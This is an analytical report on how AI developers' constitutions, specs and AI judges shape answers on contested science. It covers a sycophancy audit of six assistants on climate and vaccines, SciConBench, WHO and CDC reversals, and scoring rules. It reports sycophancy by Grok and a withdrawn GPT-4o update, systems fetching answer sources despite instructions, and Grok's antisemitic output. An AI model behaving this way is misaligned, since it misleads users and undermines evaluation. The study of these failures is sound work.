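The February 2025 edition was more specific about users with mistaken beliefs. A model could acknowledge why a user held a view but was not to change its own stance just to agree. It was also supposed to give competing positions proportionate attention, based particularly on the evidence for them. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to tell people things they might not want to hear, while respecting their right to reach their own conclusions, and rules out even white lies. OpenAI's post says that politeness should not extend to white lies that could amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interests.

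Businesses that build products on these models can adjust some of this behaviour. Anthropic lets them switch off balanced perspectives, for example in an application for practising debates, but they may not have Claude give false information that could deceive users. OpenAI makes a narrower promise, that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never intentionally use its hidden instructions to the model to compromise objectivity.

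### How the texts enter training

Anthropic describes the constitution as crucial to training and the final authority on how Claude should behave. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. These uses resemble the two stages of the 2022 method, but the descriptions omit the prompts, the judge and the share of training that depends on the constitution.

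Anthropic also writes more specific guidelines, which must be consistent with the constitution, and it may use some of them in training without publishing them widely. It gives the example of guidance on how to weigh search results that differ in reliability. Outsiders may never see such a guideline, though it could affect an answer about vaccines more than any general passage on honesty.

OpenAI deliberately leaves its training recipe out of the Model Spec, which it calls "an interface, not an implementation". It uses different methods to teach different kinds of behaviour. OpenAI aims for the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of what its models currently do, so a model may not yet have been trained on the latest text. It gives three other reasons why models depart from the Spec. Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, it cannot cover every situation,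 and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update that had been trained with user approval added to the reward. The February edition of its Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, but the rule did not prevent training from producing it.

With its March 2026 post, OpenAI released a set of tests that cover as many statements in the Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. It reports that newer models comply better, though part of the gain comes from testing older models against more recent rules. Such tests can show that a model departs from the Spec, but they don't measure how much the Spec contributed when a model complies.

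### Can an AI judge recognise the right answer?

A principle that favours the more accurate answer only helps if the judge can tell which answer that is. In Krumdick's experiments, GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it had itself answered wrongly, unless it was given a correct reference. A judge that relies on general principles has no such reference.

SciConBench tests a related ability. In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Hayoung Jung describes how he and his advisers at Princeton built it from about 9,110 scientific questions, each paired with a conclusion from a Cochrane review. Cochrane is an organisation whose experts gather and assess the studies on a medical question by a set procedure. An AI system searches the web and writes its own one-paragraph conclusion, which a program compares with Cochrane's.

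The program divides both paragraphs into single facts. Precision is the share of facts in the AI's conclusion that the Cochrane conclusion supports, and recall is the share of the key Cochrane facts that the AI's conclusion covers. The main score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system gets a high F1 only if its precision and recall are both high. For instance, precision of 0.60 and recall of 0.23 give an F1 of about 0.33.

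Jung's team soon ran into leakage because the systems searched for the Cochrane reviews, even when instructed not to. Copying the expert conclusion doesn't show that a system can weigh the studies, so the team gave the systems controlled search tools that filtered out Cochrane pages and other review articles that might reveal the answer. Scores fell for every system. The best, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, reached an F1 of 0.337.

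The team also tested three products as people actually use them, with the Cochrane reviews available online:

| Product | Conclusions with at least one claim that contradicted Cochrane |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence did best but still covered only about half of the facts in the Cochrane conclusions.

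These rates count whole conclusions, so the error rate for individual claims may be lower. If a conclusion makes ten claims and each has an independent 7% chance of contradicting Cochrane, about 52% of conclusions will contain a contradiction. A true and relevant fact that Cochrane left out of its conclusion can lower precision, and therefore the F1 score. The best system was built on o3, a leading model of 2025, and newer models may do better.

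A judge in preference training has an easier task than the systems tested on SciConBench, because it compares two finished answers and may need to detect only one false claim, while those systems have to find the studies, weigh them and decide what to include. Most of the test's questions are also far less familiar than whether vaccines cause autism. The results therefore give more reason to doubt an unaided judge on the details of medical evidence than on the best-known questions.

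Finding the Cochrane review counts as leakage in this test but would be useful in training, where a developer wants the judge to find the review and use it. Web access alone does not make a judge reliable, though, because the three products could have found the reviews and still contradicted them in more than half of their conclusions. Reference-guided judging puts the expert conclusion directly into the judge's prompt, which at least removes the need to find it and choose it over weaker sources.

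### Six assistants and a sceptical user

There is more direct evidence of how current models answer the best-known questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether assistants change their answers to suit a user's politics. The audit includes 7,500 conversations on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

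In the climate conversations, a scripted user chatted with the assistant for seven turns and revealed one of five attitudes, ranging from strongly sceptical of the science to strongly accepting. The user then asked the test question and pressed twice for a direct answer, without indicating which answer was wanted. In a sixth version, the user asked the question without revealing anything first. Each of the six assistants had 50 conversations per version, giving 1,800 conversations and 5,400 answers on climate.

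Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first classified each answer as taking a position or declining to. They then scored the positions from 0 to 10, where 10 means that warming is human-caused and serious. The table gives the average scores:

| Assistant | User reveals no view | Strongly sceptical user | Strongly accepting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 |
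| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 |

The first column covers only the first answer in each conversation, and the others combine all three.

Four assistants gave sceptics practically the same answer as everyone else. All six shifted towards the user's taste when the subject was pizza, so these four were capable of tailoring their answers. Gemma, an open model from Google, usually gave the consensus answer when it took a position, but it took one in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two sceptical groups, compared with at least 96% for all other users. Its average score therefore doesn't show how often it took no position when answering sceptics.

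xAI's Grok was the exception in what it told people. In most of its answers to sceptics, it accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. In 22% and 31% of its answers to the two sceptical groups, it fully agreed with the sceptic, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Pressing Grok for a direct answer moved it towards the consensus by an average of 0.85 points each time, so its first replies tended to be the least accurate.

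Grok also scored lower with users who accepted the science than with users who revealed nothing. A tendency to accommodate sceptics cannot explain that difference. Perhaps any long personal conversation made its answers less definite. The gap of about 1.6 points between strongly sceptical and strongly accepting users therefore measures the effect of the user's attitude better than the gap of 2.9 points between sceptics and users who revealed nothing.

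A separate set of 5,400 answers on vaccine safety showed a similar pattern. On a scale where 10 means vaccines are safe and effective, Grok averaged 5.21 with strongly sceptical users and 3.71 with moderately sceptical ones. It averaged 6.98 even when given no information about the user's view. Gemma declined to take a position in 47% of its answers to strongly sceptical users. DeepSeek's average fell to 8.67 with moderate sceptics, while the averages for GPT and Claude hardly changed with the user's attitude. GPT-5.5 alone scored these answers, and Timoneda presents them only as a check on the climate results.

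The audit's smaller differences are uncertain for several reasons. The main climate results exclude answers that the two judges classified differently. Among answers to users with a stated attitude, this removed about 27% of Gemma's and 14% of Grok's. Both judges were also among the six assistants tested, although the main findings hold with either judge alone. Timoneda checked the scores against human judgments only for answers about abortion.

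The scripted sceptic also never argued with the assistant's answer. Timoneda cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, who found that sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. The four steady assistants might therefore do less well with a sceptic who kept disputing the evidence.

Several current models give the consensus answer on climate without being shown a reference, which is encouraging for training because such a model would probably also prefer that answer as a judge. But a judge that reads the whole conversation also sees the user's opinions. If it shared Grok's tendency, it might favour a softer answer for a sceptic, and training would teach the next model to soften its answers for sceptics too. A developer could test for this by showing the judge the same pairs of answers after conversations with sceptical users and with users who accept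 the consensus.

### Grok as a "consensus machine"

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather had a better impression of Grok eight months before the audit. In *Consensus machines*, a November 2025 post on Skeptical Science, he describes people on X, Musk's social network, asking Grok to settle arguments and getting answers they did not want. He found it "surprisingly consistent" in giving scientifically accurate answers on climate, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified food.

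Hausfather's explanation does not involve a constitution. A language model first learns which statements are common and consistent across a huge body of text, where mainstream scientific views are well represented. Preference training then favours answers that people consider good, and web search can add recent evidence. He argues that these steps usually pull answers towards the mainstream, so a user has to make an effort to get a model to doubt climate change.

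The two accounts of Grok mostly agree on climate. When the user revealed no view, Grok averaged 9.64, close to the other assistants. It departed from the consensus in long conversations with someone who had described their doubts, whereas Hausfather observed short public exchanges. His impression is harder to reconcile with the vaccine results, where Grok averaged only 6.98 even with no information about the user.

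Grok may have changed. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 on abortion and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users but still accommodated conservative ones. No such comparison exists for climate. Hausfather's observations are also informal, with no count of questions or errors, so they can't establish how often Grok was right in 2025.

### Why the audit cannot credit a constitution

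A detailed public statement of principles is evidently not necessary for an assistant to give steady answers on climate. Claude and GPT did so, largely in line with their makers' published principles, but DeepSeek and Mistral were just as steady, and Timoneda identifies OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents as the most explicit public statements of this kind. Hausfather's explanation, that models mostly repeat the mainstream view they learned from text, would fit all four.

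On abortion, the same two assistants followed their makers' stated aims less closely. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid sharing personal opinions by default. Claude usually avoided this, but it took a position in 35% of answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of answers to everyone else. OpenAI wants its models to have no political agenda, yet GPT took a position in 93% of answers and adjusted that position to the user. Since the assistants can depart from the published aims on one topic, following them on another is weak evidence that the published text caused the behavior.

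A developer can influence an answer through training, hidden instructions, a program that blocks certain requests, or a filter that changes the answer before the user sees it. Companies disclose only part of this, so Timoneda concludes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which of these produced the behaviour. When another model supplies the training labels, the written rules are at least one step further from the final answer.

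The two companies' own published evaluations do not settle the matter either, because both compare finished models and so cannot separate the effect of the principles from everything else in training. As Timoneda describes them, OpenAI uses about 500 prompts, written in five versions with different political slants, and Anthropic asks for opposing positions on paired prompts. OpenAI presents its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) as a measure of whether ChatGPT is objective by default.

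### Experiments that change the principles

To measure the effect of a constitution, a researcher has to change the text and keep the rest of the training the same. Anthropic's researchers have done this, though not to test popular scientific misbeliefs. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared principles aimed at particular faults, such as a desire for power, with a single instruction to do what is best for humanity. The general instruction worked surprisingly well in their largest models, though specific principles gave finer control over specific harms.

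In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. The similar scores suggest that these two sets of principles did not much change what the models knew, though neither set was designed to improve scientific accuracy.

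A small change of wording can have wide effects. In 2025, for example, xAI added a line to Grok's hidden instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Hausfather recounts that Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic insinuations. The line was an instruction to a finished model, not a training principle, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. Still, its explicit requirement for good evidence did not prevent the offensive claims.

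None of these cases tests contested science on its own, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The most useful comparison would train three copies of one model with the same judge and prompts, changing only the principle the judge applies. The first principle would require only helpfulness, the second would also require accuracy, and the third would add that the facts must not change with the user's opinions. Specialists could then grade each copy's answers about vaccines, climate and genetically modified food, using conversations like Timoneda's and others in which the sceptic argues back. If all three copies gave the same answers, the wording would have made little difference, and the developer would do better to improve the judge's knowledge.

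## When the expert authority is wrong or changes its position

Developers will often rely on an official body to improve a judge's scientific knowledge. In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) was wrong about how COVID-19 spreads, as were many infection-control specialists. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its account of vaccines and autism, although specialists had not changed theirs. A reference answer copied from either body at the time would have taught a model something false or misleading. Precautions against one kind of failure do not always work against the other.

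### The WHO on airborne spread

On 28 March 2020, the WHO announced on Twitter that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It called the opposite claim misinformation and made an exception only for certain medical procedures (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022, *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*). The WHO believed people caught the virus from contaminated surfaces and from large droplets that soon fall to the ground. Its critics thought people also inhaled the virus in aerosols, which can float for hours. Handwashing and keeping a short distance from others protect against droplets, but protecting against aerosols requires ventilation and well-fitting masks.

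The direct evidence was limited. Eleven days earlier, van Doremalen and colleagues had reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the virus survived in laboratory-made aerosols throughout a three-hour experiment. The WHO objected that the machine producing the aerosols did not resemble a human cough, and noted that an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases had not reported airborne spread. After a choir rehearsal in Washington State on 10 March, 53 of the 61 people present fell ill, but investigators did not publish their findings until May.

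*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a sociological study of the dispute, identifies mistakes in how the WHO interpreted such evidence. In its documents, the WHO treated close-range spread as a sign of droplets, but aerosols also infect people mostly at close range. Its advisers defined anything larger than five microns as a droplet, although air can carry particles of up to 100 microns over long distances. They also tended to treat a lack of evidence for aerosol spread as evidence against it. Most members of the advisory committee were hospital clinicians trained in infectious diseases, and neither the guideline nor the evidence review that followed had an aerosol scientist as an author.

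Jimenez and colleagues trace the mistake to the early twentieth century. The American health official Charles Chapin argued in 1910 that infections rarely spread through the air, partly in reaction to the older theory that bad air caused disease. His view became standard. Even after researchers showed in 1962 that tuberculosis was airborne, specialists accepted only a few other diseases as airborne, mainly those that spread between rooms.

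More than 230 scientists challenged the WHO in an open letter on 6 July 2020. The WHO changed its position slowly:

| Date | The WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2020 | The director-general calls the virus airborne, then corrects himself |
| 28 March 2020 | Not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
| 9 July 2020 | Spread by aerosols from coughing, speaking or breathing "has not been demonstrated" |
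| November 2020 | Recommends ventilation without explaining the change |
| 30 April 2021 | Spread by aerosols is important |
| December 2021 | One web page clearly describes airborne spread at short and long range |

Both accounts of the dispute criticize the WHO, and Lidia Morawska, who led the open letter, co-wrote the paper by Jimenez and colleagues. The dates in these accounts are easier to check than their explanations of the WHO's motives. But Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist at the time, said when she left in 2022 that the WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

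If a developer had copied the WHO's advice in March 2020 to write a reference answer to "Can I catch COVID-19 from someone across the room?", the answer would have said no and advised the user to wash her hands and keep her distance. A judge using the RefEval prompt would have marked down an answer that suggested opening a window, because it contradicted the reference and added advice the reference didn't contain. As in the earlier worked example, training with a judge that consistently followed this reference would have made nearly all of the model's answers to the question wrong.

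A developer could have written a better reference answer that month by giving the WHO's view, adding that some aerosol specialists disagreed, and mentioning fresh air as an inexpensive precaution. *CLINB*'s scientists would have labelled such a question Open. The developer's mistake would have been to treat it as settled because an official body did. YouTube made a similar choice in 2020, when it banned medical claims about COVID-19 that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities.

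### The CDC on vaccines and autism

Until 19 November 2025, the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page contained the sentence "studies have shown that there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing ASD" (autism spectrum disorder). In the new version, the agency calls the denial of a link "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has "not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed, with an asterisk. The CDC explained in a footnote that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee.

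The CDC cited no new evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. The four official reviews in its timeline date from 1991 to 2021. Its most recent evidence was a July 2025 study of more than 1.2 million Danish children, which found no association between autism and the aluminium in vaccines. In *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, FactCheck.org explains that the CDC picked out two of the study's 15 supplementary figures and tables to cast doubt on that result. The study included more than 540 secondary comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of those would look significant even if aluminium had no effect.

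The revised page is correct on one narrow point. In 2012, the Institute of Medicine found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Researchers had mostly tested particular suspicions, such as the MMR vaccine, a mercury-based preservative, aluminium and the number of vaccines, rather than each vaccine separately. The old page's sweeping sentence omitted this. But no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so "not ruled out" applies to almost anything. For example, the psychiatry professor David Mandell told FactCheck.org, nobody has proved that driving during pregnancy does not cause autism.

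Scientific and medical bodies rejected the change. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) cited more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries. The American Medical Association and the Infectious Diseases Society of America also objected, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*. The WHO restated in December that there was no causal link between vaccines and autism, as Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026) reports. Debra Houry, a former chief medical officer of the CDC, said the agency's scientists had taken no part in the decision, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

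The health department edited the page again in July 2026, while Cassidy was deciding whether to support a nominee for CDC director. The edit added the sentence "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism" (Owermohle, 2026, *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website*). The page still said that studies had not ruled out a link, according to Mother Jones' *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again* (2026). Cassidy first called the edit a sign of good faith but conceded three days later that it was not a good-faith attempt to stop misinformation. On 30 July he said the administration was committed to further changes (Owermohle, 2026, *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote*).

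The department had promised to update the page with results from its own research into the causes of autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that by mid-August the research had passed its deadline without producing evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. President Trump had nevertheless ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for autism.

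In the August 2026 Annenberg survey, 55% of adults said the AAP's statement was closer to their own view and 18% chose the CDC's, IBTimes Australia reports. Still, in an experiment with more than 2,900 US adults, those who read the CDC's new statement thought vaccines were riskier, and were less willing to be vaccinated, than those who read the old one. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) reports that the effect did not depend on political affiliation. A chatbot trained to repeat the new statement might have the same effect on its users.

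### How often medicine reverses itself

Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, read ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice proved no better than a simpler or older alternative. Another 138 supported the practice, and 79 were inconclusive. Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) later identified 396 reversals in about 3,000 randomised trials from three leading journals, or 13%. This rate is lower partly because many of the trials tested new treatments rather than established practices.

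Respected bodies have endorsed some of these mistakes. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until age three. It withdrew the advice in 2008, and a randomised trial in 2015 found that eating peanuts from infancy reduced peanut allergy among high-risk children by about 80%. The AAP's good judgement about vaccines and autism therefore doesn't justify copying all of its advice into an answer key.

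However, the share of medical knowledge that is wrong can be much lower than the 40% reversal rate among tested practices. Trials are expensive, so researchers usually run them when they already doubt a practice, and editors of leading journals may prefer surprising results. For example, if 50 of 1,000 practices are mistaken, and researchers test 80% of the mistaken ones but only 6% of the sound ones, they will test 40 mistaken practices and 57 sound ones. About 41% of the tested practices will fail, although only 5% of all practices are mistaken.

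The central claims of contested science have also been tested more thoroughly than most medical practices that turn out not to work. Doctors often adopt a treatment before a large trial has been done, because it ought to work or because small studies look promising. Researchers have already tested many times whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Neither study of reversals measures how often a finding with that much evidence behind it turns out to be wrong.

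### When a consensus deserves trust

In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) proposes conditions that could help a developer tell a well-founded consensus from mere agreement. People can agree because of pressure, shared interests or luck. Miller argues that shared knowledge is the best explanation for their agreement when they use the same terms and standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, and they come from varied backgrounds.

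In *Why Trust Science?*, Naomi Oreskes (2019) argues that no single scientific method guarantees truth, so trust depends on a diverse community of specialists examining each other's claims and responding to objections. She also looks at cases where science went wrong, including eugenics, and finds that some scientists objected at the time.

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Peter Vickers (2022) argues that a claim is very unlikely to be overturned if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it without hedging, and if they form a large, international and diverse community.

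Here is how the WHO's statement and the consensus on vaccines compare:

| Condition | "COVID-19 is not airborne", March 2020 | "Vaccines do not cause autism" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and standards | Clinicians and aerosol scientists defined droplets differently | Researchers largely agree on how to test for a link |
| Different kinds of evidence agree | Laboratory results pointed to possible airborne spread | Cohort and case-control studies agree on the MMR vaccine, though there is less evidence on some other vaccines individually |
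| Varied specialists agree | Many aerosol scientists disagreed | Specialists in several fields and countries agree |
| Critics get a proper answer | The WHO called the claim misinformation | Researchers tested one suspected cause after another |
| At least 95% would state it plainly | Very unlikely if aerosol scientists count | Very likely, at least for the MMR vaccine |

The WHO's statement meets none of the conditions. The CDC's revised statement also fails, because the agency's own scientists had no part in it and specialists elsewhere rejected it. Nor does it weaken the consensus, since an agency can change its website while specialists' views stay the same.

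These conditions are easier to apply in hindsight. In March 2020 a careful outsider could have found out who sat on the WHO's committee and noticed that other scientists disagreed, but the confusion over definitions was harder to see. *How did we get here*, a history of the terms "droplet" and "aerosol", links some of the shifting official advice to a mismatch between the old definitions and what researchers now know about airborne particles. The conditions will also reject some true claims, because 95% of specialists may take years to accept a new discovery. Developers can tolerate this, since they can describe such a claim as probable in the reference until more specialists accept it.

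### Who decides which experts count

These tests seem to require the expertise they are meant to replace, because someone has to decide which scientists are relevant, whether two kinds of evidence are really different, and whether critics have been properly answered. In 2020 the WHO could have claimed near-unanimity by counting only specialists in hospital infection control. An anti-vaccine group can complain that medical bodies exclude its experts.

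Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, replies that ordinary people can check a good deal about an expert without judging the science. They can find out whether someone has published research in the field, has a financial interest in the outcome, or keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it. These checks would have established that the open letter's signatories were serious researchers whose evidence deserved an answer, though they would not have settled how COVID-19 spreads.

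Another reply is to define the group of relevant experts in several ways and compare the verdicts. Adding aerosol scientists changes the verdict on airborne spread, so that question should have counted as open. The verdict on vaccines and autism stays the same whether the group includes paediatricians, epidemiologists, immunologists or autism researchers. Choosing which neighbouring fields are relevant still takes some judgement, but much less than deciding the scientific question itself.

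Neither reply fully protects against someone who can choose the experts. According to Nautilus, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee with people who had expressed anti-vaccine views like his own. Relying on that committee's credentials or unanimity would give a developer no protection, so the developer would need to compare the committee's advice with that of specialists Kennedy did not appoint.

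### Rewarding 95% confidence

Experts can be right to trust a claim without being certain of it. Suppose specialists are 95% confident in a claim and a rubric awards one point for stating that it is true. A judge who reads the criterion strictly will give the point to "This is true" but not to "This is about 95% likely". With β at 5, that one-point lead multiplies the odds of the flat assertion by exp(5), or about 148. If 20% of the model's answers were flat assertions before training, about 97% would be afterwards. The result would be the same if specialists were only 60% confident, because the reward doesn't depend on their confidence.

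A proper scoring rule avoids this. Under such a rule, a forecaster expects the best score from reporting the probability that he or she actually believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a well-known example in 1950:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. If a claim has a 95% chance of being true, an answer that states probability q has an expected score of

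0.95 × (1 − q)² + 0.05 × q² = 0.0475 + (q − 0.95)²

This is lowest when q is 0.95. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the answer gave to what turned out to be true. The table compares both rules with the simple criterion.

| Stated probability | Points for flat assertion | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
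|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.0491 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.0500 | Infinite |

An answer of 95% scores only 0.0025 better than certainty on the Brier score. With β at 5, that difference would multiply the odds by just 1.01, so almost any preference for confident prose would outweigh it. A developer could multiply the score by 400 to raise the difference to one point. The logarithmic score penalises false certainty much more strongly, but its penalty can be infinite, so a developer would have to cap it for training.

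A more serious problem is that the developer doesn't know whether the claim is true. If the answer key lists it as true, a program will enter 1 as the outcome every time. The Brier score then becomes (1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 100%, so the model still learns to express certainty. The developer can avoid this by putting the experts' probability, 0.95, in the key and scoring the answer as (q − 0.95)². It could also score the model on many claims that researchers later settle, so that overconfidence worsens its score on those that prove false.

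The 95% figure should come from the specialists rather than be used as a default. Using it for the MMR vaccine and autism would imply a one-in-twenty chance of a link, far more doubt than the studies justify.

### A fallible key and less reliable raters

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5% of items and the majority of raters on 30%, and that their errors are independent. These are the expected results for 1,000 items:

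| | Raters right | Raters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Key right | 665 | 285 |
| Key wrong | 35 | 15 |

Using the key leaves 50 wrong labels instead of 300, a net gain of 250. If the key's errors are independent of the raters' errors, using it corrects 285 of the raters' labels but replaces 35 correct labels with wrong ones. If the errors are not independent, the number of correct labels replaced can be anywhere from 0 to 50, but the net gain is still 250.

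That comparison counts every item equally. The key does more harm than good if each of the 35 new mistakes is more than about eight times as important as each of the 285 corrections (285/35). This could happen because a wrong answer about airborne spread in 2020 would have affected advice on masks, schools, offices and hospitals, while many of the corrections might concern questions that few people ask.

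Label counts also don't measure how thoroughly a model learns the labels. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the starting model gives the false answer 20% of the time and β is 5. Raters prefer the false answer 60–40 on items they get wrong, and the true answer by the same margin on items they get right. Training on their votes produces false answers 65% of the time on the items they get wrong and 3% on the items they get right, for an average of about 22%. Training on a judge that follows the key in 90% of comparisons almost eliminates false answers where the key is right and almost guarantees them where it is wrong, for an average of 5%.

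The key is still much better at a 5% error rate, but the break-even point falls from 30% to about 22%. On the 35 items where the key is wrong and replaces raters' correct judgments, the share of false answers rises from 3% to nearly 100%. A developer who looked only at the overall average would see a large improvement and might never notice these errors.

The error rates in this example are assumed. Audits of individual answer keys have found error rates well above 5% on very difficult questions, and nobody has measured the rate for central claims in contested science.

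### Safeguards for a reference answer

A reference that cites studies instead of an agency does not change when the agency edits its website. This would have completely protected a reference on vaccines and autism when the CDC revised its page in November 2025. It would have helped less in March 2020, but the author would have had to list the evidence that COVID-19 was not airborne and might have noticed how little there was. The CDC's revised page also cites many studies, so citations alone are not enough. The author should use systematic reviews where they exist and report each study's main result, which would have ruled out the CDC's use of the Danish figures.

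Checking several official bodies also works better for the CDC case than for the WHO case. The AAP, the American Medical Association and the WHO all contradicted the CDC's new statement, so comparing their positions would have exposed the problem at once. But in 2020, many national bodies followed the WHO. The CDC's October 2020 brief repeated the mistaken argument that spread at close range was evidence against airborne transmission. A developer should therefore count two bodies as independent only if each has reviewed the evidence itself.

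The IPCC has a standard vocabulary for claims that are less than certain. It rates confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how consistent it is. When it can estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90%, "extremely likely" for at least 95% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. In its 2021 report, the IPCC called human influence on warming "unequivocal" but gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide.

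On this scale, the evidence in March 2020 might have supported low or medium confidence that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it did not support a capitalised "NOT". The scale would also be more precise than the CDC's phrase "not ruled out", which could describe a chance of 40% or one in a million. However, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that people interpreted the scale's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped. A rubric could therefore require both the words and the numbers.

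Every reference should also have a date and a scheduled review. With a review every three months, a reference written on 28 March 2020 would have come up in late June, just before the open letter, and again in late September. By then a reviewer who read the research would have had good reason to change it, but one who only checked whether the WHO had changed its position would have kept the mistake until at least the following spring. A program that automatically updated references from official websites would have copied the CDC's error within a day. When official wording changes, someone should ask what new evidence supports the change, and the old reference should stay in use until there is an answer.

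Correcting the reference does not correct models that have already learned from it. The developer also needs a record of which models learned from each reference, so that it can retrain them or put the corrected answer in their instructions.

Finally, the developer can record who disagreed and why. In the example above, the key and the raters disagree on 320 items. Specialists who reviewed all of them would find 35 of the key's 50 errors, or about one error for every nine items reviewed. They would miss the other 15 because the raters made the same mistakes as the key. Disagreement among specialists is probably a better signal. If a developer had noted in March 2020 that aerosol scientists objected, it would have known whom to ask. The record should guide reviewers rather than go straight into the answer, since mentioning every objection would create false balance on settled questions.

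### A government standard for truthful AI

Governments can also influence what counts as a correct answer through the AI systems they buy. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The other principle requires ideological neutrality and names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid. Agencies must include both principles in their contracts, and a vendor that violates them may have to pay for shutting its system down.

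The order's truth-seeking principle is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI already ask of their models, and the order does not mention vaccines or climate. A model that told a federal employee that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism would comply on any ordinary reading. But the order lets the government decide whether a vendor has complied, and the government's own health agency, the CDC, calls that answer "not an evidence-based claim". An official could cite the CDC's page to argue that a truthful model must describe the question as uncertain. No agency is publicly known to have made this argument.

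The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day as the order, recommended removing references to misinformation and climate change from a widely used federal guide to managing AI risks. The guide is voluntary, and removing those references would not directly change any model's answers.

If an agency objected to an answer about vaccines, the vendor could give the agency a version of the model with separate instructions, change the model for all customers, or defend the answer. To defend it, the vendor would need the studies and reviews behind its reference answer. If that reference cited only the CDC, its source would now support the agency's objection.
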